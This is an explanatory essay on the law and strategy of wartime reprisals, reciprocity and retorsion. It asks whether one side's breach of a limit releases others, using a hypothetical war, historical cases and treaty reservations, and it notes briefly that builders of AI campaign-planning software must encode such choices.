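# Whether one broken limit in war should release others, for human commanders and AI planners

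## Limits in war and the ways a breach can be answered

States at war usually limit what they do to each other. They take prisoners instead of shooting them, spare hospitals and leave certain weapons unused. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, require much of this restraint. Governments add to it through public promises or by matching the enemy's restraint. Lawyers, strategists and ethicists have long debated what should happen to these limits when one side breaks one. The injured side might drop the same limit, drop different ones, drop all of them, or carry on as before. Each answer has had serious defenders, and the people who build military planning software now face the same choice.

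Two imaginary states, Blue and Red, are at war. Each observes five limits: it does not kill prisoners, strike power stations, use gas, sink hospital ships, or send forces into a neutral neighbour. Then Red begins killing prisoners and continues to do so, and Blue has no doubt about the facts. Which of Blue's limits, if any, should change?

A *limit* is a restraint that a side observes in war, whatever its source. A *breach* is an act that crosses a limit. The killing is a breach whether Red's government ordered it or the guards at a single camp acted on their own. The *counterpart* is Blue's version of the limit Red broke, in this case the rule against killing the Red soldiers Blue holds. A *release* is permission that Blue believes Red's breach has given it to drop a limit. Blue can be wrong about having a release, in law or in morals, and it can have one and decline to use it.

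### Where the five limits come from

The law is fairly settled on prisoners of war and hospital ships, which the Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, lists both in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023) among the people and objects that a state may not attack even in response to an enemy's crimes.

A limit on attacking power stations can be partly legal and partly declared. The law protects a power station as a civilian object unless its military use makes it a lawful target, so a station that feeds an arms factory may be open to attack. Suppose Blue announced at the start of the war that it would not attack any of Red's power stations. Only that declaration protects the stations that are lawful targets, while the law also protects the rest.

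The restraint on gas in the Second World War shows how law and tacit understanding can support the same limit. The main powers in Europe did not gas each other's armies, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that the treaty explained their restraint. In passages of *Arms and Influence* collected in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he argues that the protocol only supplied an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose, under threat of retaliation in kind. The United States held back even though it had not ratified the protocol. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) adds that such an understanding has to be simple, because the two sides cannot negotiate the details. "No gas" is clear to everyone, while "gas only on soldiers" or "gas only in defence" would leave each side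 guessing what the other meant.

The neutral border has legal backing too, since Blue has a duty to the neighbour not to cross it. Enemies can also recognise such a line without talking. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan or the port of Pusan. Schelling treats these as tacit limits, which each side communicated by what it did and did not do.

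Whether Blue breaks the law by dropping a limit can depend on where the limit came from. Shooting prisoners would be illegal, but if Blue goes back on its promise about the power stations that feed arms factories, it may break only its word.

### Reprisal, reciprocity, revenge and retorsion

If Blue answers Red's killings with a harsh act, how that act is classified depends on Blue's purpose and on whether the law would ordinarily forbid it.

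A *belligerent reprisal* is an otherwise unlawful act in war that a side takes to make the enemy stop its own violations. It is a form of coercion, in which Blue signals that it will stop when Red does. The law sets strict conditions on reprisals and bans many outright, but their purpose alone rules out many acts. As Schmitt explains, Blue may not carry out a reprisal in anticipation of a breach, or after a single violation that it has no reason to think Red will repeat, because there is nothing to stop in either case. An act with no prospect of changing Red's conduct does not qualify either.

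*Reciprocity* makes Blue's obligation conditional on Red's conduct. In *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, Sean Watts (2009) distinguishes two forms. Under the first, the law applies only to parties that have taken on parallel commitments. The second, reciprocity of observance, lets a party suspend or end its compliance when the other side commits a breach. The rule against killing prisoners, for example, would stop binding Blue for as long as Red ignores it. In a reprisal, Blue is still bound by the rule but claims a temporary exception to it.

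Reprisal and strict reciprocity lead to different conclusions if Red's government has lost control of its camp guards. Pressure on that government can no longer save any Blue prisoners, so a reprisal would serve no purpose. Under strict reciprocity, Blue would still be free of the rule because Red is not keeping it.

Reprisals are harder to separate from reciprocity in practice. Francesco Romani, in the Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* (2025), argues that defining reprisals as coercive fits legal theory better than it fits what warring parties say and do. They also retaliate to punish, to restore an equality that the first violation upset, and to settle what the rules between them are. Romani points to Russia and Ukraine, which both spoke of "symmetrical responses" in the spring of 2025. If Romani is right, many acts that governments present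 as reprisals rest on reciprocity.

Reciprocity also has a looser sense, which Bryan Peeler calls "diffuse" in the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026). A state that practices it keeps the rules to sustain a shared practice and its own reputation, and expects no immediate return from the enemy. Diffuse reciprocity does not lead to retaliation, whereas conditional reciprocity can release a side from a limit. A Blue that thinks in the diffuse sense could value reciprocity highly and still keep every prisoner alive.

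In *revenge*, Blue harms Red because it thinks Red deserves it for what it has done, and nothing Red does afterwards gives Blue a reason to stop. In April 2022 a Russian attack on the railway station at Kramatorsk, in Ukraine, killed 58 people, many of them civilians trying to flee. Someone had painted "payback for our children" on the weapon. The law never permits revenge, so governments have a strong incentive to call it something else. The same act can serve both motives, and an outsider may have only the government's statements to judge by.

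*Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, lists embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. Shane Darcy (2003), in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, treats retorsion as a response to lawful conduct, while the Commission also allows it in response to unlawful conduct. The wider definition is more useful here because killing prisoners is plainly unlawful. Retorsion can also take place within the war. Blue promised to spare the power stations that feed arms factories, though no law required it to. Blue can therefore withdraw that promise and attack the stations, within the ordinary rules on targeting, without committing a reprisal.

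The everyday word "retaliation" does not distinguish between these cases. *Reprisals*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, reserves it for a lawful response to an unfriendly act, while Darcy uses it for both reprisals and retorsion.

### In kind and not in kind

Frits Kalshoven, who wrote the classic book on belligerent reprisals, gives the usual definitions of two types. A reprisal is *in kind* if it violates the same rule the enemy broke, or a closely related one, and *not in kind* if it violates an unrelated rule. Blue answers in kind if it shoots Red prisoners, and arguably also if it only stops their food parcels. Its reprisal is not in kind if it destroys a power station that the law protects. Kalshoven notes that in both cases the harm falls mainly on people who had no part in the original crime.

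People can disagree about which rules are "narrowly related." The rules on prisoners and on hospital ships could be considered closely related because both protect people who can no longer fight, or unrelated because one concerns camps and the other ships.

Whether a response is in kind also depends on which enemy act it is supposed to answer. When Russia attacked Ukraine's power infrastructure, President Putin cited the earlier strike on the Crimean Bridge and damage to the power lines of the Kursk nuclear plant. The Russian attacks look like a response in kind to the damage to the power lines, but not to the strike on the bridge. Schmitt considers them unlawful regardless, but the example shows how easily a government can supply a matching grievance after the fact.

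### The release table

Blue's whole policy on releasing limits fits into a grid called the *release table*. Each row is a limit that Red might break, and each column is one of Blue's own limits. A filled cell means that breaking the row's limit releases the column's limit. The diagonal cells pair each limit Red might break with Blue's counterpart.

| Red's breach | Blue: prisoners | Blue: power stations | Blue: gas | Blue: hospital ships | Blue: neutral border |
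|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills prisoners | match | proportion | all | all | all |
| Strikes power stations | all | match | all | all | all |
| Uses gas | all | proportion | match | all | all |
| Sinks hospital ships | all | proportion | all | match | all |
| Crosses neutral border | all | all | all | all | match |

Each cell is labelled with the narrowest view on which Blue would fill it. Someone who holds that a breach releases only its counterpart fills only the five cells marked "match". If Red killed prisoners, Blue could then kill prisoners too, but the limits on gas, hospital ships, power stations and the border would still hold. A defender of proportionate response fills those five and some others. The grid shows one possible selection, in which Blue may also strike power stations if Red kills prisoners, uses gas or sinks hospital ships. Someone who holds that a side loses the protection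 of the rules by breaking them fills all twenty-five cells. Someone who holds that no breach by the enemy can ever release a limit leaves the table empty.

These are four of many possible patterns. Red's killing of prisoners concerns only the top row, whose five cells can each be full or empty, so there are 32 possible answers to it. The full table can take more than 33 million forms. In one variant that reverses the idea of matching, Blue could leave the prisoner cell empty and fill the one beside it. Blue would then be striking a power station because it refuses to shoot captives.

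The table is cruder than real policy because it leaves out how much Blue may do, for how long, and on whose order. This matters little for tacit limits, which on Schelling's account hold only when they are all-or-none. The table fits the law of reprisals less well, because under that law the response must not be excessive compared with the breach, which is a matter of degree.

### Why the counterpart can be hard to find

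Blue may be unable to use the diagonal of the table, though it looks like the easy part. Blue may hold no prisoners, Red may have no hospital ships at sea, or Red's power stations may lie beyond the reach of Blue's aircraft. The International Law Commission faced the same difficulty when it wrote rules for countermeasures, the non-forcible peacetime counterparts of reprisals. It declined to restrict an injured state to matching measures, partly because the state might be unable to take them. In the example, if Blue holds no Red soldiers, Red can kill captured Blue soldiers without fearing for its own, and a policy of strict matching does not change that.

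Sometimes the injured side could answer a breach in kind but refuses to. The Commission warned that a rule allowing only responses in kind would "place a premium on outrages" to which the victim would not and should not descend. Abraham Lincoln's order of July 1863, during the American Civil War, said that the Union would execute a Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier whom the Confederacy killed in violation of the laws of war, and would put a prisoner to hard labour for every Union soldier whom it enslaved. The Union would not enslave anyone in return, so Lincoln chose hard labour as the closest substitute.

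An act can also have effects beyond those covered by a single rule. If Red strikes a power station, water pumps may stop and hospitals may lose power. Blue then has to decide whether to match the act or the harm. It could strike a power station of the same size, but if Red's hospitals have generators and Blue's did not, the harm will be far smaller. To match the harm, Blue may have to attack the waterworks directly, breaking a rule that Red never set out to break.

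The neutral border is different because Blue owes this limit to the neighbour, not to Red. If Red marches through the neighbour's territory and Blue responds by entering it too, Blue injures a state that has done nothing wrong. The Commission holds that a countermeasure against one state does not excuse a wrong to a third. Schmitt reports universal agreement that neutral states may not be the target of reprisals, and cites a 1930 arbitration that condemned Germany for destroying a Portuguese ship in answer to British violations. Red's breach alone does not justify Blue's entry, though Blue might have other grounds, for instance if the neighbour cannot or will not expel Red's forces.

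The hardest problem is how Blue describes what Red did. Red shot prisoners at one camp, but Blue can also truthfully say that Red killed people in its power, violated the Geneva Conventions, or broke the laws of war. Each description is wider than the last and makes more of Blue's limits look like "the same" limit Red broke. Under the widest description, a commander who sincerely believes in dropping only the matching limit will drop them all.

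An AI campaign planner is software that proposes or chooses military courses of action under stated aims and limits. *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Military Times, 2026) describes Smack Technologies' Omega, which sequences strikes over a month or two and gives commanders options with their pros and cons. The US Department of War (2026) is developing AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A human commander can leave most of the release table blank until a decision is needed. But a planner that ranks Blue's options after Red has killed prisoners must treat a strike on a power station as either permitted or forbidden, so its builders have to fill in the table or let the software learn one from its training.

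## The view that a breach releases only the matching limit

The simplest release table marks only the diagonal, so each breach releases the matching limit and nothing else. People who defend this policy expect some limits to fail in any long war, and they mainly want to preserve the ones the enemy has not broken.

If both sides follow the matching rule, a limit can fall only after somebody breaks that same limit without provocation. No rule that releases more limits guarantees this. If Red kills prisoners and Blue kills prisoners in reply, the matching rule releases no other limit. But if Blue also allows itself to reply by striking a power station, Red can strike one back while still following the matching rule. Two limits have then fallen, although Red's only unprovoked breach was killing prisoners.

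### Morrow's firewalls

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, developed the theory behind this view in draft chapters for a New York University law seminar, published in *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009) by the university's Institute for International Law and Justice. Morrow argues that the laws of war divide conduct into issues and direct retaliation to the issue on which the violation occurred. If one side breaks the rules on prisoners, the other retaliates in its own treatment of prisoners but keeps following the rules on gas and shipping. Morrow calls these separations *firewalls*, and they allow some standards to hold in a war while others collapse.

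The argument rests on game theory. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no side can do better by changing only its own conduct. War has many equilibria, some far more restrained than others, so the two sides also need what Morrow calls a common conjecture, a shared understanding of how each will act. That understanding has to cover what happens after a breach. Treaties help to create it because states negotiate them in public and ratify them. On this account, a firewall is part of what the enemies expect of each other. If Blue answers a killing of prisoners by using gas, Red has to work out again which of Blue's other limits still stand.

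Firewalls matter more because breaches are often hard to interpret. Soldiers sometimes break rules against orders, and the enemy cannot always tell whether their government approved. Morrow calls this difficulty *noise*, and it affects some issues much more than others. A soldier can decide alone to shoot a man who is trying to surrender, but he can use gas only after a commander hands out the weapons. In Morrow's data on wars from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, states complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians, and the ranking roughly follows how much scope individuals have to break the rules. If killing prisoners released the enemy from the limit on gas, that limit, which governments control fairly well, would depend on the discipline of the worst platoon at the front. This is probably the best argument for keeping issues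 separate.

Another possible reason why responses to a breach stay on the same issue comes from Morrow's model of the battlefield, in which two soldiers meet and each decides whether to break a given rule. Each scores 0 if both keep it and −1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the victim scores V, for vulnerability. When V is −3, a soldier who expects the enemy to break the rule does better to break it too, since −1 is better than −3. When V is −0.5, the soldier does better to keep the rule even if the enemy breaks it.

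V measures one particular danger, which a soldier can reduce only by changing the conduct that exposes him to it. American troops in the Pacific stopped honouring white flags after Japanese soldiers used them to lure men into the open. In Europe, American medics began to carry weapons after repeated German attacks on them. Neither response needed a theory of retaliation or gave anyone a reason to break unrelated limits, such as the ban on looting museums. Still, the IILJ draft also describes extreme cases in which abuse of protected status, and the reactions to it, wiped out the distinction between military targets and protected people. The separation between limits is weakest when an enemy exploits a protection that several rules share.

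In Morrow's formal model of the agreement between states, once either side uses one banned strategy, all the banned strategies become available to both, so there are no firewalls between the limits. Firewalls could still fit the model, because a game with many equilibria may have some in which each issue has its own punishment. But this only makes firewalls possible, not likely, which is why Morrow (2014), in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, looks for them in the statistical record.

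Morrow's issues are also wider than Blue's five limits. The data set has nine issues, including prisoners of war, treatment of the wounded, treatment of civilians, conduct on the high seas, and chemical and biological weapons as a single issue. Shooting captives and cutting their rations fall under the same issue, while sinking a hospital ship could plausibly fall under two. Someone who follows Morrow would therefore fill in blocks along the diagonal of a detailed release table, and would permit more than someone who allows only the same act in response.

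### Why a matching answer is easier to read

Schelling reached a similar position by thinking about communication. In the passages of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, he describes enemies who bargain over how to fight as well as over who will win. They bargain mostly through their actions, so their limits have to be simple enough to recognise.

The same is true of replies. Blue wants Red to understand what provoked the reply and what would end it. Schelling compares this to a farmer who ties a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it. The farmer could make the dog just as uncomfortable in other ways, but the chicken connects the punishment to the offence. Schelling saw the same habit in diplomacy, "a tendency to keep things in the same currency". If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, he expected Washington to restrict the travel of Soviet ones rather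 than retaliate over fisheries.

Suppose Blue bombs a power station the day after it learns that Red has shot prisoners. To Red's commanders, the bombing could be retaliation for the shootings, the start of a campaign against the electricity grid, or preparation for an offensive. Blue can announce its reason, but Red has grounds to doubt it, because states sometimes use an earlier incident as an excuse for something they already wanted to do, a motive Schelling himself mentions. A reply that concerns only prisoners is easier to believe because it would be a poor excuse for another plan. It also shows that Blue is still observing its other limits.

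Critics have questioned whether force communicates this well. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), an American politics blog, argues that Schelling's approach led to badly wrong conclusions in Vietnam. Schelling thought that an enemy who saw a quarter of Hanoi destroyed and the rest spared would grasp both the threat and the restraint. According to the blog, neither the message nor the recipient is that clear. This objection is strongest against messages that depend on amounts, and Schelling also regarded differences of degree as poor landmarks. But a matching response can fail too. If Red's government does not know what its camp guards did, Blue's killings will look to it like the first breach. Morrow similarly warns that an enemy may mistake a large response in kind for a new violation.

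Schelling was describing a habit, and he knew of exceptions. When Syrian artillery fired on civilians in late 1964, Israel responded with aircraft, although both sides had until then fired only from the ground. Schelling had heard that the Israelis thought a serious departure from routine deserved a departure in return. Their response matched the breach in seriousness but not in kind. So Schelling gives good reasons to prefer a matching response, but he does not show that the other side would be unable to understand a different one.

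The gas war of 1915 illustrates how matching can confine retaliation to gas without stopping it from escalating. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and claimed to have broken no rule, because the Hague agreement of 1899 banned only gas projectiles. Britain and France replied with cylinders once they had them. In February 1916, France became the first to breach the explicit ban on gas shells. Retaliation that began as an exact match had moved from cylinders to shells in less than a year.

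### How states have written releases into treaties

Several states have specified in writing when an enemy's breach would release them from a limit. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use in war of both gas and germ weapons. Britain, France and many others joined it with a reservation, a statement that modifies what a state accepts. Under Britain's reservation, the Protocol would no longer bind Britain towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect the prohibitions.

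Mitchell, in *Does One Illegality Merit Another?*, explains that reservations of this kind turn the Protocol into a "prohibition on the first use of gas". A state attacked with gas can respond with gas without relying on the law of reprisals. Because this is reciprocity of observance, the usual conditions on a reprisal, such as trying other remedies first and keeping the response proportionate, do not apply. The Protocol would therefore not prevent a state with such a reservation from answering a small gas attack with a very large one.

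The *trigger* of such a clause is the enemy conduct that sets it off. The trigger can be broad while the release is narrow, or the other way round. The standard reservation is broad in both, because a breach of any part of the Protocol frees the state from all of it. The United States ratified in 1975 with a different reservation. If an enemy broke either prohibition, the United States would be released from the ban on gas and similar substances but not from the ban on germ weapons. It could accept this narrower release because it had already renounced germ weapons in 1969.

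| Enemy's breach | Strict matching releases | Standard reservation releases | US reservation of 1975 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gas | gas | gas and germ weapons | gas |
| Uses germ weapons | germ weapons | gas and germ weapons | gas |

The American text matches the release to the breach when the enemy uses gas, but it also allowed the United States to answer germ weapons with gas as a substitute, so it is not quite the model of a matching release that people sometimes take it to be. A follower of Morrow might not mind, since the data set counts both weapons as a single issue, but someone who wants exact matching should. Both kinds of reservation also allow a release in response to an ally's conduct. If Red's ally used gas and Red did not, Blue could still use gas on Red. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has since ruled this out for its members by forbidding them to use chemical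 weapons in any circumstances.

The United Kingdom attempted something more careful in a statement it made in 1998, when it ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that strengthens the protection of civilians and bans reprisals against them. The statement concerns Articles 51 to 55, which protect civilians, civilian objects, cultural sites, things people need to survive (such as crops and drinking water), and the natural environment. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks in violation of these articles, the United Kingdom claims the right to take measures that "the Articles in question" would otherwise prohibit. It may do so only to make the enemy stop, and only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning and the highest level of government has approved the measures. The measures must be proportionate and end when the violations do.

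The wording of that phrase about the articles allows two readings. It may refer to the particular article that the enemy broke, so that an attack on a cathedral could release only attacks on cultural sites. Or it may refer to the whole group, so that an attack on a cathedral could release attacks on civilians too. In the release table, the first reading fills five cells on the diagonal and the second fills a block of twenty-five. On either reading, the statement rules out anything that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid, so the release does not extend to prisoners of war, however many civilians an enemy kills.

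These texts show that a government can write down a limited release before a war begins. They also show that careful drafting matters, because a release that seems to match the breach may also cover a second weapon or a whole family of rules.

### When there is nothing to match

A policy of matching is of little use to a side that cannot respond in kind. In the Second World War, Allied submarines attacked Italian merchant ships, and Italy had no real chance to retaliate. North Korea could not retaliate when United Nations forces bombed its cities. Schelling observed that the North Vietnamese were in the same position in 1965.

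A side may also have already abandoned the matching limit. When German V-weapons (flying bombs and rockets) began to hit Britain in 1944, the British were already bombing German cities and had no restraint on city bombing left to give up. Morrow records in *Order within Anarchy* that Churchill advocated chemical attacks on German cities in response. Britain never carried them out, and the limit on gas survived.

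Defenders of matching can argue that the injured side has other options. It can wait until it has the means to reply in kind, as Britain and France did in 1915, or use lawful pressure, such as the threat of trials after the war, which Churchill also made. Defenders can add that breaking a different limit in reply often achieves nothing. Japan, which had no means of bombing American cities in return, passed an Enemy Airmen Act in 1942 that made air raids on Japan punishable by death. A colonel later testified that the aim was to prevent further raids and to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. The raids went on, and one in June 1945 destroyed 22 percent of the buildings in Fukuoka. On 15 August, after the emperor had announced the surrender and there were no more raids to deter, officers there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen.

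One case proves little, especially one from a country that was losing so badly. The replies also don't answer the main complaint. In Morrow's model, a side that gains from violations and need not fear a response is unlikely to keep any agreement. Firewalls make the weaker side's position worse because they confine its response to the one issue on which it is helpless. North Korea, for instance, held United Nations prisoners, and strict matching would have forbidden it to use them as leverage to protect its cities. That rule protects the prisoners, who took no part in the bombing after their capture, but it does nothing for the people being bombed. Defenders of the policy have to accept this drawback.

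### When the matching act is useless

Sometimes Blue can match the breach but would gain nothing by it. According to the IILJ draft, submarine warfare in the world wars was lopsided in this way, because it helped one side win and offered the other little advantage. Germany could hope to cut off Britain's supplies by sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain had far less to gain by doing the same to Germany, whose overseas trade it was already blockading.

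Defenders can argue that this result is desirable. If a breach released whatever Blue would find most useful, Blue's commanders would have a reason to look for breaches, exaggerate them and perhaps welcome them. They would gain little from inventing a breach that released only a useless act. Schelling's account of escalation also supports the defenders. A state may respond to an enemy's new step because its own military position has worsened, or because it wants to answer the breach of a rule. The two motives call for different decisions. If Blue needs to hit power stations to win a battle, it has to justify the strikes on military and legal grounds, and Red's treatment of prisoners does not help Blue's case.

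The difficulty is that a matching response that does Blue no good may not harm Red either. Suppose Red gains *g* each month from its breach and Blue's matching response makes Red lose *m*. If nothing else restrains Red, the response gives it a reason to stop only when *m* is greater than *g*. When Red has hardly any merchant ships at sea, *m* is close to zero and Red continues its breach. Similarly, in Morrow's model, an agreement that relies on responses in kind can hold only if each side loses more from the other's violations than it gains from its own.

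However, an act can harm Red without being useful to Blue. Mistreating prisoners does not help Blue win battles, but Red's government may care a great deal about what happens to them. The defenders' reply therefore works for only some limits, and Blue would have to judge each case by what Red stands to lose.

### When the matching act is abhorrent

The view is hardest to defend in the case Blue began with. Red has killed prisoners, and the matching act is for Blue to kill the Red soldiers in its camps, who had no part in those killings.

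Most defenders would say that a release is only a permission. Blue may decline to use it, keep its captives alive and keep all its other limits. Armies have sometimes shown such restraint. Morrow's data contain seven cases in which one side treated enemy wounded humanely although the enemy often committed major violations against its own. But Morrow takes the small number as a sign that such restraint is rare, so a policy that relies on it would be hard to follow for soldiers who have just buried their comrades.

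Blue could also choose a milder response within the same issue, as Lincoln did when he substituted hard labour for enslavement. On Morrow's wide definition, Blue would still be matching if it cut its prisoners' rations. But the law now leaves little room for this. Mitchell recounts that states took reprisals against prisoners so often in the First World War that a 1929 convention banned them outright, where before they had arguably been legal. Blue can still withdraw privileges that go beyond what the law requires, such as football matches, but that would be a weak response to a massacre.

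Nor can defenders simply exempt acts that are too cruel. If they do, a separate principle, something like a ban on killing helpless people, replaces matching as the test of which limits Blue may drop. That principle also protects the patients on hospital ships. The neutral border has to be exempt too, because Blue owes that limit to its neighbour, and so does gas if Blue has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Of the five matching releases, only the one for power stations is left, and where the station counts as a civilian object, Blue would need a statement like the British one to use even that release under Additional Protocol I. Blue could then perhaps strike a power station in return for a strike on one of its own, but the killing of its captured soldiers, a far worse crime, would release nothing.

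## The view that other limits may be dropped in proportion

Under strict matching, Blue has no acceptable response when Red kills captured Blue soldiers. On the proportional view, Blue may drop a different limit, such as the one on attacking power stations, as long as the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm Red has done. The main form of this view is the traditional law of belligerent reprisals. States accepted reprisals because they had no reliable way to enforce the law during a war, and they attached strict conditions because a reprisal is itself a deliberate violation of the law.

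### The conditions on a lawful reprisal

The conditions come from customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, because states generally follow it and accept it as law. Lindsay Moir lists seven conditions in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*. The enemy must have broken the law first, and the reprisal must aim to make it comply. The injured side must give reasonable notice and announce the reprisal as such. It must have tried the alternatives, keep its response proportionate and get approval at government level. It must stop once the enemy complies.

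Blue therefore has to find out what happened before it retaliates. If shells killed Blue's soldiers in their camp, for example, Red may have been aiming at a barracks next door. The Lieber Code, which the Union drew up for its armies in 1863, allowed retaliation only after "careful inquiry," and the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual keeps this requirement.

Blue then has to try protests, demands and lawful pressure, and to warn Red of what will follow. Schmitt's article for the Lieber Institute treats the warning more as a way to make sure the enemy understands the choice it faces than as a formality. Skipping these steps can cause a legal defence to fail. Stuart Casey-Maslen, in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals with Weapons* (2025), recounts the trial of Milan Martić, the leader of a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia, who ordered an attack on Zagreb with cluster munitions in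 May 1995. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to treat the attack as a lawful reprisal, because it was not a last resort and nobody had given a formal warning.

The decision also has to be made at the highest level of government. A British commander who wants to carry out a reprisal must ask the Ministry of Defence, and the Cabinet has to approve. All this takes time, and Red's guards may shoot more prisoners while Blue investigates, warns and waits.

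### Whether a reprisal must match the breach

Customary law does not require a reprisal to match the breach it answers. Kalshoven's definition, which Darcy quotes in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, covers violations meant to stop an enemy from violating "the same or another rule". Schmitt explains that a reprisal may break a different rule, use different means and differ in nature from the breach, because proportion is about harm. In its Manual, updated in July 2023, the Defense Department likewise states that a reprisal need not be identical to the enemy's violation or of the same type, but should not be unreasonable or excessive by comparison. The Department adds that identical reprisals are the easiest to justify because they don't require comparing unlike things.

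Some states have reserved a narrower right of reprisal than customary law would allow them. Kalshoven, for example, reads the British statement of 1998 as preserving only reprisals in kind.

For the worst breaches, modern law often forbids Blue to respond in kind, because treaties now ban reprisals against prisoners and many other protected people. In Casey-Maslen's example, an enemy tortures prisoners. The injured side may not torture anyone in return, but it could potentially use expanding bullets or blinding lasers against enemy soldiers on the battlefield. It could not use gas if it has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose ban is absolute. Moir similarly concludes that, for states bound by Additional Protocol I, lawful reprisals are limited to otherwise unlawful uses of lawful weapons, or uses of weapons whose ban is not absolute, against targets that are already legitimate.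 Anyone who defends the remaining law of reprisals is therefore mostly defending responses that do not match the breach.

### How the law treats countermeasures in peacetime

The International Law Commission reached a similar position on countermeasures. In the chapter *Countermeasures* of its 2001 commentary, it gives three reasons for not requiring a countermeasure to concern the same obligation that was broken. The injured state may have no matching measure to take. States also owe some obligations, such as those on human rights, to individuals as well as to each other, and considerations of humanity rule out many matching measures. But the Commission also thought that a measure was more likely to be necessary and proportionate if it concerned the same obligation or a closely related one.

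The Commission's warning about outrages to which a victim should not descend comes from a draft. In the August 2001 debate on the text, one member, Economides, asked why a state would be "descending" if its countermeasure matched the wrong but not if it took a different countermeasure. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2706th meeting* (2001) shows that James Crawford, who led the project, considered the sentence correct and useful but would not insist on it, and the Commission left it out of the final commentary. Economides had a point, because a response that differs from the original wrong can still be terrible. For example, a strike that cuts off a hospital's electricity may kill more people than Red's camp guards did.

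A dispute between France and the United States shows how hard proportion is to judge even in peacetime. In the 1970s France refused to let Pan Am switch aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris, and the United States replied by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles altogether. An arbitral tribunal accepted this response in 1978 after considering the airlines' losses and the importance of the principles at stake. The dispute was about money, on the same routes, and both governments presented evidence, yet the tribunal admitted that it had to settle for a "very approximative appreciation". One arbitrator, Reuter, had serious doubts about the result.

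In the other case, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. The response was disproportionate even though it was closely connected to the wrong, since both concerned the same project.

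An exact match with the original wrong does not make a response acceptable either. In 1980, during the Tehran hostage crisis, Larry Hammond, an official at the US Justice Department, advised that seizing Iranian diplomats would clearly be proportionate, while reducing their immunity from prosecution would be harder to justify. The second measure was milder but harder to defend because it required a comparison. In the case about the same hostages, the International Court ruled that no state may violate diplomatic immunity even in response to a wrong, as the Commission recounts in *Countermeasures*.

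The Commission's tolerance for unlike measures is also easier to accept in peacetime than in war. A state should, as far as possible, choose countermeasures it can reverse, and it must suspend them once the wrong has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. Blue could restore landing rights to Red's airline, but it cannot undo the deaths a blackout causes.

### The argument from asymmetry

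The best argument for the proportional view is that strict matching rewards an enemy for choosing its breaches well. If Blue holds no prisoners and Red has no hospital ships, Red can mistreat prisoners and attack hospital ships without risking any response in kind. Red's planners can work this out in advance by comparing what each side has to lose under each limit.

Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose killing prisoners gains Red 4 units a month by freeing guards and food for the front. Blue has no prisoners, so it cannot respond in kind, and Red keeps its gain of 4. If Blue strikes power stations instead, Red loses 6 a month. Red is then 2 a month worse off overall as long as it kills prisoners, so it does better to stop.

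A reprisal works only if Blue stops its strikes when Red stops the killings. If Blue continues, Red loses 6 a month without the killings and only 2 with them, so it has a reason to go on killing. The legal requirement to end a reprisal once the enemy complies is therefore part of what makes a reprisal work.

The proportional view is probably easiest to defend when Blue withdraws its promise to spare the stations that feed arms factories. This is a form of retorsion, so Blue drops an unrelated limit without carrying out a reprisal.

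A supporter of matching might answer that Blue could rely on an ally. Schmitt agrees with the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein that a member of a coalition may carry out a reprisal when the victim lacks the means. An ally with longer-range aircraft could hit power stations that Blue cannot reach. But an ally's reprisals would not help Blue's captured soldiers in the same way, because no state may carry out reprisals against the prisoners it holds.

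The more serious difficulty is that Red can use the argument from asymmetry too. Like North Korea, Red could find that it can answer the bombing of its cities only by acting against the prisoners it holds. Supporters of the proportional view can reply that some limits, including those that protect captives, must never be broken in response. The treaties support this reply, but it leaves a side whose only leverage is its prisoners as helpless as it was under strict matching. In practice, the argument helps most when a side has several kinds of target within reach, and this will often be the stronger side.

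### Reprisals as a way to restore parity

The reprisals discussed so far are meant to make the enemy obey the law. Romani, in the Lieber Institute article, instead stresses the wish to restore equality between the warring parties. This idea goes back at least to two twentieth-century lawyers, Julius Stone and (for a time) Hersch Lauterpacht, who concluded from the world wars that retaliatory violations could change outdated rules when states were unable to revise them by treaty.

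Romani's book *Belligerent Reprisals from Enforcement to Reciprocity* (2024) develops the theory, presenting reprisals as a way to pursue both formal and substantive equality of rights and obligations between the parties. The distinction matters for the release table, though the two kinds of equality seem to have different implications for it.

Formal equality means that the same rules bind both sides. If Red ignores the rule on prisoners, formal equality would at most free Blue from that rule, which is the matching view. Substantive equality concerns the actual position of the two sides. If Blue holds no prisoners, it gains nothing from being free to mistreat them and remains worse off than Red. To restore the balance, Blue would have to respond not in kind, by breaking a different rule. Romani describes reprisals in civil wars as concerned with the "overall equilibrium" between the parties,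 which also fits this reading.

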